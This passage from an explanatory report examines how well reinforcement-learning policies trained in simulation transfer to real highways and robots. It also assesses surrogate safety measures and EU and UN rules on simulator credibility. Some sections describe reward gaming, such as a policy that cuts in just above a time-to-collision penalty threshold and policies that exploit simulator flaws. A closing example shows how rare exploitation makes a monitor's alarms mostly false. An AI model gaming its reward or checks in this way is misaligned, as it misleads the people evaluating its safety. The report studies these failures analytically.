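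Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the data suggest smoother traffic but do not establish a fuel saving. In simulation, the deployed policy did not improve miles per gallon in free-flowing traffic, but it raised them by 3 percent at a bottleneck and by 21 to 30 percent in a stop-and-go wave. Those simulations assumed that 4 percent of vehicles were automated. *CIRCLES*, the US Energy Department's record of the project, puts the real share at more than 2 percent locally. Without a measured fuel saving on the road, nobody can calculate the sim-to-real gap.

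Smoother traffic would not show that the training was responsible, either. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same experiment, a single car with a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations behind it. More than 80 cars had used ordinary cruise control on Monday, so the team could repeat the distance comparison for that day. A better test would randomly assign the whole fleet to either the policy or ordinary cruise control about every ten minutes.

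### Learned speed limits on the same highway

A second learned system has controlled the electronic speed limit signs on Interstate 24 since March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, trained it on a simulated 11-kilometre stretch of road with eight signs, using the commercial microsimulator TransModeler. The same policy now controls 67 sign locations over 27 kilometres. Every 30 seconds it sets a limit between 30 and 70 mph at each location, based on nearby radar readings and the limit at the next sign downstream. The reward has three terms: one discourages high limits in congestion, and the other two encourage lowering limits smoothly before a queue and keeping them high when the road is clear.

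In the simulator, only 5 percent of drivers obeyed the signs. The policy was therefore less likely to depend on drivers' cooperation than one trained among drivers who always make room.

Several rules restrict what the signs can show. One removes in advance any choice more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream, and these removals don't count as corrections. Others keep the posted limit close to the actual traffic speed or below a local maximum. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy ran without correction up to 98 percent of the time, excluding signs with a lower local maximum, which the training had not included. With the same signs excluded, the figure fell to 87 percent in the eastbound rush hour, when the choices are hardest. With all signs counted, it was 81 percent westbound and 87 percent eastbound.

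The system is mainly meant to warn drivers. If traffic slows below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should already show 30. Zhang and colleagues checked whether it did on 15 mornings, partly with the same cameras that had filmed the 100 cars.

| System | Data it used | Data used to score it | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
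| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned policy | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Earlier rule-based system | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |

The first two rows describe the same policy on the same road. The radar averages away short slowdowns, so they were missing from both the policy's observations and the data used to score it, and the policy looked better than it was. For the third row, Zhang and colleagues calculated that finer data would have removed nearly half of the missed warnings without retraining; they did not change the actual signs. Those misses came from the policy's observations, so neither a better reward nor more realistic simulated drivers would have prevented them.

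The crash figures are much weaker evidence about the policy. Zhang and colleagues report that the crash rate was 26 percent lower in the year after the signs started in June 2023 than in the year before. But the earlier rule-based system ran for most of that year, and the learned policy ran for only about three and a half months.

Crashes where the signs were showing reduced limits, or would have been, fell 14 percent, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes elsewhere rose 12 percent, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26 percent seems to be the sum of these two changes. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 percent. If crashes happen independently, a change as large as the 14 percent drop would occur by chance about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, which is much less likely to be due to chance.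 But that result is for speed limit signs in general, and it doesn't distinguish the effect of the learned policy from that of the rules it replaced.

### Driving among copies

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from Apple's Gigaflow project that learned by driving 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself, with no human driving data. It then beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which are benchmarks built by other groups. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

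Doing well in three outside simulators is good evidence that the policy does not depend on some quirk of Gigaflow, but it is not evidence of how the policy would do on a road. The other vehicles in these benchmarks replay recordings, follow a formula or run a script, so the tests never include a person who reacts to the policy. The benchmarks also give the policy other vehicles' positions directly, which leaves out camera and radar errors. The 17.5-year figure describes simulated traffic and cannot be converted into a crash rate for real streets.

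In self-play, copies of a policy can develop habits that work only because every copy shares them, such as a particular way of deciding who goes first at a junction. The 2026 work that added a small amount of human data to self-play addresses this problem, but its collision and realism figures also come from simulated scenes.

### A simple simulator that beat a detailed one

Robots make it easier to see why a transfer failed, because engineers can repeat the same task dozens of times. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators* (Antonova and Cruciani, 2017), a Baxter robot holds a tool between two fingers and has to turn it to a given angle. It swings its arm while loosening and tightening its grip, so the result depends on friction, which is hard to model.

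Antonova and Cruciani wrote a simulator with only two moving links and a basic friction formula. They varied the friction by 10 percent and added random delays of up to 10 percent to the robot's actions. The trained policy succeeded in about 93 percent of 30 trials on the real robot. With a second tool, whose friction they had never measured, it succeeded in about 83 percent.

They also trained policies in V-REP, a general-purpose simulator that people considered fairly accurate. On the real robot, these policies swung the tool in random directions and dropped it.

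Antonova and Cruciani attribute the failure to V-REP, which carried out commands almost instantly and exactly. Baxter gives up speed and precision to be safer and cheaper, and its arm responds late. A policy trained with almost instant responses will therefore tighten the grip too late. The reward was simple and sensible. It gave more points the closer the tool came to the target angle and a bonus for stopping there, so it is hard to blame for the failure.

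Adding the same delays to V-REP and training again would have made the comparison stronger, because the two simulators differed in more than their timing, and the noise in the simple one may have helped by itself. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), which reviews earlier field experiments, reports that noise in the observations and actions during training reduced travel time by 5 percent in a test with model cars at a miniature roundabout. Still, the pivoting results show that a rough simulator that includes important effects such as delays can work better than a more accurate one that omits them.

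### Policies that fail but still help

A simulator can be useful even when no policy trained in it can do the real task. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm on pushing a puck to a target. A policy trained in simulation and transferred directly failed in all six trials. They then used the simulator to train a set of policies that moved the puck in varied ways, ran those on the real robot, and trained a new policy on the data. This approach solved the task in all six trials.

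For example, suppose the puck must slide 30 centimetres, and the simulator's friction coefficient is 0.2 when the real one is 0.4. The solution learned in simulation is to release the puck at about 1.1 m/s, but at that speed the puck stops after 15 centimetres on the real table. Repeating the same push gives no information about faster ones. Exploratory policies push at many speeds, so some of their pushes will be close to the 1.5 m/s that the real table requires. Exploring needs much less precision than solving the task, so it can still work when a simulator error makes the simulated solution fail.

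Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove a general version for systems whose transitions have a suitably simple structure. If the simulator misplaces up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the next-state probability, direct transfer cannot reliably get closer to the best real policy than an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Using exploratory policies from the same simulator can get closer, and the number of real trials needed grows far more slowly than it would without them.

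The proof assumes that only the dynamics differ between simulation and the real world, and that the reward is the same. Real-world exploration therefore corrects a simulator error but not a reward error. For example, a car that explored real ramps with average speed as its reward would only get better at finding places to park that raise the average.

### Precautions and missing failures

In the successful transfers, the engineers had a good idea of where their simulator was wrong. Antonova and Cruciani knew that friction and delay were uncertain, and the speed limit team expected drivers to ignore the signs. Both highway teams also restricted the policy's choices and used real data before giving it control. Zhang and colleagues fed live sensor readings to their policy without displaying its choices, then revised the surrounding rules until they were satisfied with its behavior.

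These precautions protect against both kinds of fault. Limiting the speed setting reduces the harm from a bad reward as well as from a bad simulator, so engineers cannot tell from a successful transfer which fault they had to worry about. Failures are more informative, and those on the robots point to the simulated dynamics: instant control in V-REP, a mismatch between the real and simulated puck, and Muratore and colleagues' inability to transfer policies trained on a single version of the simulator, without domain randomization.

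But all three of those failures appear in papers that also present a method that worked. A team with only a failed transfer to report has little to publish. If 40 teams attempt a transfer and 10 succeed, and nine of the successes and five of the 30 failures are published, the success rate in the literature will be 64 percent when the true rate is 25 percent.

Selection also happens within a project. Before the Interstate 24 test, Lee and colleagues used simulated results to choose among 24 combinations of 12 vehicle controllers and two versions of the program that recommended speeds. The chosen combination's simulated scores are therefore probably too high, for the same reason that the highest-scoring of ten equally good policies looks better than it is.

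Reward errors may be missing from the record for a different reason. Jang and colleagues' first two rewards produced crashes in simulation, so those policies were never tried on a highway. A count of failures on real hardware leaves out every reward error caught before that stage, and so would understate the trouble that rewards cause.

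## Can results from simulation count as safety evidence?

Road testing alone can't easily establish that a learned driver is safe, because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 100 million kilometres, a learned driver must cover about 300 million kilometres without one before its makers can be 95 percent confident that its rate is no higher. Simulated kilometres cost very little, so developers would like to count them as evidence too.

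Whether simulation results can count as safety evidence depends on the claim. The claim that a policy is safe is about how one trained driver behaves on real roads. The claim that a training method produces, reduces or detects unsafe behavior is about how training works. These two kinds of claim are easy to confuse, but they require a simulator to be accurate about different things.

A claim about a policy depends on how often it causes harm:

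$$\text{crashes per kilometre} = \sum_k f_k\, c_k$$

Here $f_k$ is how often per kilometre the policy gets into situation $k$, and $c_k$ is the probability that the situation ends in a crash. A simulator has to get both right, at least for the situations that contribute most to the total. A claim about a training method may hold even if both numbers are wrong, but only if the behavior has the same cause inside and outside the simulator.

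### A crash rate of zero

Suppose a learned driving policy cuts in sharply once every 1,000 kilometres, and one in 200 of the real drivers behind it is looking at a phone and hits the car. The cut-ins then cause one crash every 200,000 kilometres. In a traffic model whose drivers always brake in time, the crash probability $c_k$ for this situation is zero, so the simulated crash rate for cut-ins is zero however far the policy drives. Multiplying that rate by a correction factor can't fix the estimate, because the result is still zero.

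Collisions in SUMO come from gaps in its rules. Its standard car-following formulas leave out distraction and fatigue, which cause many real crashes. Repeatedly driving into the car ahead in SUMO is enough reason to reject a policy, but a low collision count is a much weaker reason to put one on a road.

### Counting near-collisions

Engineers can learn more from such a model by counting near-collisions, which can happen even when every driver brakes in time. They call this count a surrogate safety measure because it stands in for a count of crashes.

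The usual basis is the time to collision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines this as the time before two road users would collide if their speeds did not change. For one car behind another,

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

When the learner cuts in 5 metres ahead of a car that is 5 m/s faster, the time to collision is 5 / 5, or 1 second. An analyst who counts anything below 1.5 seconds as a conflict would record one here, even though the simulated follower reacts instantly and brakes in time to prevent a crash.

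The method can't recover conflicts that simulated drivers never get into. For example, a real driver who looks up late from a phone may come within a second of hitting the back of a queue of traffic, while a simulated driver who watches the road at every step slows down long before that.

Time to collision also ignores severity. A gap of 5 metres closing at 5 m/s and a gap of 20 metres closing at 20 m/s both give 1 second, but if nobody braked, the faster impact would involve 16 times as much energy. A car following 3 metres behind another on a motorway has no finite time to collision as long as their speeds match, although most people would call that dangerous.

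### Do simulated conflicts predict crashes?

FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) presents SSAM, the best-known program for this kind of analysis. SSAM reads the vehicle paths that a traffic simulator produces and counts the conflicts, by default those with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds or less. FHWA wanted such a tool because crashes are too infrequent and random to reveal a bad design quickly, and an unbuilt design has no crash record.

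The U.S. Department of Transportation planned to first test a modest hypothesis, that two intersection designs would produce different numbers of simulated conflicts. Checking whether high simulated counts went with high real counts would make sense only if that hypothesis held.

For the field validation, engineers modeled 83 signalized four-way intersections in British Columbia and compared the simulated conflicts with crash records from insurance claims. The fitted relationship was

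$$\text{crashes per year} = 0.119 \times (\text{conflicts per hour})^{1.419}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.41, so conflicts accounted for roughly two-fifths of the variation in crashes. Conventional formulas based on traffic volume fitted the crash records better.

That comparison weakens the result considerably. Busy intersections have more crashes and more simulated conflicts, so some correlation would appear even if the simulator modeled nothing about danger except the number of cars. A conflict count is useful only if it improves on crash predictions based on traffic volume alone. But the volume formulas summarize existing intersections, so they offer little help with a new layout or an unfamiliar kind of driver.

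The simulation did worst on crossing conflicts, such as a car turning left into the path of oncoming traffic, which it produced too rarely. One would expect this, because the simulated drivers wait for a safe gap, while some real drivers misjudge it.

Later studies compared simulated conflicts with conflicts observed on the road, which avoids the randomness of crash records. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) used 80 hours of data from ten signalized intersections. After calibration, the simulation matched the observed totals and rear-end conflicts reasonably well, but it was a poor indicator of conflicts caused by unexpected maneuvers such as illegal lane changes. Essa and Sayed (2015), in *Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, used video of an intersection in Surrey, British Columbia, and also found a good correlation after calibration. However, the simulated conflicts happened in noticeably different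 places from the real ones, which suggests that a model can get the number of conflicts right for the wrong reasons.

For a learned driver, the weakest step is converting conflicts into crashes. The 2008 data had around 20,000 simulated conflicts for every crash, but that ratio describes human drivers at ordinary intersections in one province. A learned driver may cause fewer conflicts but have a larger share end in crashes, because the people around it do not expect them. Or it may cause many conflicts that it resolves by braking quickly. For the same number of conflicts, the formula would give the same answer in both cases.

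### When the policy trains on the count

A conflict count can also stop indicating safety because a policy has optimized it. Suppose the reward penalizes any time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The policy may then learn to cut in 8 metres ahead of a car that is closing at 5 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 1.6 seconds and no penalty.

A follower who reacts after one second and brakes at 4.5 m/s² closes the gap by 7.8 metres and misses the learner by about 20 centimetres. If he brakes at 4 m/s², he hits the learner. In a simulator with faster drivers, SSAM would report no conflicts. An engineer who evaluates a policy with surrogate measures should therefore choose some that were not in its reward, and look at the whole range of times to collision instead of counting only those below one cutoff.

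### Europe's credibility assessment

Under EU law, an automated vehicle must not increase the overall risk to its occupants and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. This is a claim about a policy, and manufacturers may use simulation to support it. If they do, they have to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. The European Commission requires them to document the following in a "simulation handbook":

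1. Management: store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, and trace each result to its version and settings.
2. Staff: show that the people who validate and use the simulator are competent.
3. Data: describe the data used to validate the models, how they were calibrated, and whether the data cover what the simulator is meant to reproduce.
4. Scope: state the assumptions and limitations, and justify how large a difference between simulation and reality is tolerable for each test.
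5. Criticality: judge how serious the consequences of a simulator error could be, which determines whether a tool needs the full assessment.
6. Verification: look for coding faults, estimate numerical errors, and find the parameters that affect the results most.
7. Validation: compare simulated and real measurements, such as speeds, times to collision and the moment of braking, and meet the thresholds set for them.
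8. Uncertainty: estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

Some of these steps resemble the error checking that traffic engineers do, such as comparing the software's output with exact solutions. Unlike the American traffic guidelines, the regulation also makes manufacturers validate the particular toolchain they use.

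But the regulation contains no numerical thresholds. The manufacturer proposes them and argues that they are good enough. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator, but it doesn't have to.

No step in the assessment addresses policies that are tested in the same simulator they trained in. The closest is a verification requirement that manufacturers show they explored the input parameters widely enough to identify combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. Searching for the simulator's errors is the right idea, but this search is much smaller than training. An engineer who tries 20 values each for the gap, the speed and the closing speed runs 8,000 tests. A driving policy that chooses among three actions ten times a second has about $7 \times 10^{23}$ possible sequences in five seconds, and the training algorithm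 concentrates on the ones that earn a high return.

Another clause makes the problem harder by requiring the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. That may be a fair extrapolation for a controller written by engineers, but a trained policy is likely to end up in scenarios where the simulator is wrong in ways that favor the policy.

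An assessor who wanted stricter checks could still find support for them in the existing text. The criticality step has to cover how far the simulated results influence the driving system, and using them to train the system gives them about as much influence as they can have. The uncertainty step calls for comparing different modelling approaches whenever possible, which could include testing the policy in a simulator it has never seen.

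The regulation also has safeguards outside the credibility assessment. Its driving tests include lane changes with a vehicle approaching from behind, including some where the lane change should not happen. A policy that relies on SUMO's followers to brake for it would probably fail if the approaching vehicle on a test track did not brake. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on safety in service and show that the results are consistent with the earlier assessment. If the simulator was too optimistic, the error should appear in these reports, though the vehicles will already be on the road.

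The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the credibility assessment unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, as a step toward approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers.

### The UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, and the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

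The forum drafted two versions because countries regulate cars differently. One is a UN Regulation for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides how much of it to adopt through its own procedures.

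According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, both texts rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a "safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence that includes simulation results, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In June, a proposed amendment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. In September, delegates were still working on a guidance document to help authorities interpret the rules.

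*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes parts of the UN Regulation that require assessors to check that simulated, track and road tests together cover the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Judging the three together is sensible because a track test can fill a gap that the simulator leaves. But coverage describes only which situations the tests include, and a simulator can model those situations incorrectly. For example, running the five-metre cut-in 10,000 times with followers who always stop would cover it thoroughly and produce no crashes, even if real followers sometimes fail to stop.

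Like the EU rules, the provisions these sources describe do not require a manufacturer to disclose that a policy was trained in the same simulator used to test it, or to repeat the tests in a different one.

### American practice

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for public comment on the draft Global Technical Regulation, including its rules on test environments. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, although the draft may influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

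Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that safety cases need independent assessment. Without it, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. This concern is especially strong for simulation, because an outsider who reads only the results can't tell whether the simulated drivers were unusually forgiving. Consumer Reports also asked for the distance driven to accompany crash reports. An engineer would need the number of crashes per kilometre on the road to check a simulated crash rate.

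### What developers publish about their simulators

In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London reports that his employer, the simulation company rFpro, checked its simulated lighting, fog and cloud against theoretical data, and its camera model against both theoretical and experimental data. He says rFpro also documents the range of settings in which each result holds. These checks matter for a policy that takes camera images as input, but they do not cover how other drivers react.

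In 2025 Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, put the realism of its whole simulator at 99.7 percent, after comparing its truck's driving in real tests with its driving in simulated copies of the same tests. Matched runs are a good way to find errors in the simulated sensors and vehicle, and few developers have published any such comparison. But an average over mostly ordinary driving is weak evidence about rare situations. A simulator that was perfect in 999 situations out of 1,000 and completely wrong in the last would average 99.9 percent, and the last situation might be the one that causes the crashes. The figure also applies only to the policies and drives that Waabi compared. A policy that trains further in the simulator may spend more of its time in situations where the simulator matches reality poorly.

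London concedes that simulation quality is inherently hard to quantify and suggests this is why the draft UN rules set no accuracy threshold. An industry group is working on standard measures.

### Claims about training methods

Box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game is excellent evidence that reinforcement learning can find and use a flaw the designers didn't know about, though it is useless as evidence of how a real robot would move. An unrealistic simulator can provide this evidence as long as it contains a flaw, and the real systems that worry people contain flaws too.

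The same reasoning supports many results about rewards. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, parking on the ramp increased the reward for reasons unrelated to how simulated drivers brake in an emergency. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimizing average speed can produce this failure, and reasonable evidence that a more capable policy can do worse on the true reward than a less capable one.

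The network size at which the behavior appeared depends on how many steps a run lasts, what the policy observes and how hard the parking strategy is to discover. A real driving system could therefore become dangerous at a different number of parameters, including a smaller one.

A comparison between training methods can reverse when the simulated traffic changes, although such comparisons seem more reliable than absolute rates, for the same reason that comparisons between road designs do. Among Lin and colleagues' merging policies, the training method that did better in fixed traffic did far worse in randomized traffic, so a researcher who had tested in only one kind of traffic would have recommended the wrong method for the other.

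A simulator can also hide a real difference in safety. Suppose one training method produces drivers whose cut-ins cause one crash per million kilometres on real roads, and another produces drivers whose cut-ins cause ten. If simulated followers always brake in time, neither method's cut-ins cause crashes in simulation, and the two appear equally safe.

Defenders of simulated experiments can reply that in these cases the researchers failed to test the cause. A researcher who says why a method works can change the suspected artifact and see whether the effect remains. For example, suppose a researcher claims that penalizing a learned driver when other cars brake makes it more considerate. The researcher could train the driver separately among followers that react immediately, after a second, or sometimes not at all. If sharp cut-ins become rarer in every case, the effect probably doesn't depend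 on perfect reactions, even if its size varies.

There is reason to expect trouble in this example because a driver who is looking at a phone does not brake before the impact. The braking penalty is therefore zero in the most dangerous case, and only a collision penalty would discourage the cut-in. The method's success among attentive followers would then depend partly on the artifact. The experiment would be worth running in a simulator even if no one knew the true proportion of distracted drivers.

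The usefulness of methods that detect unsafe behavior also depends on how common that behavior is. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of policies that exploit a simulator and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones. In a test set where 200 of 1,000 policies are exploiting the simulator, it flags 180 of them and 8 sound ones, so about 96 percent of its alarms are correct. If only one policy in 1,000 does so in practice, the monitor will flag about 11 sound policies for every faulty one, and only 8 percent of its alarms will be correct. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but an engineer who has seen ten false alarms in a row may stop investigating them.
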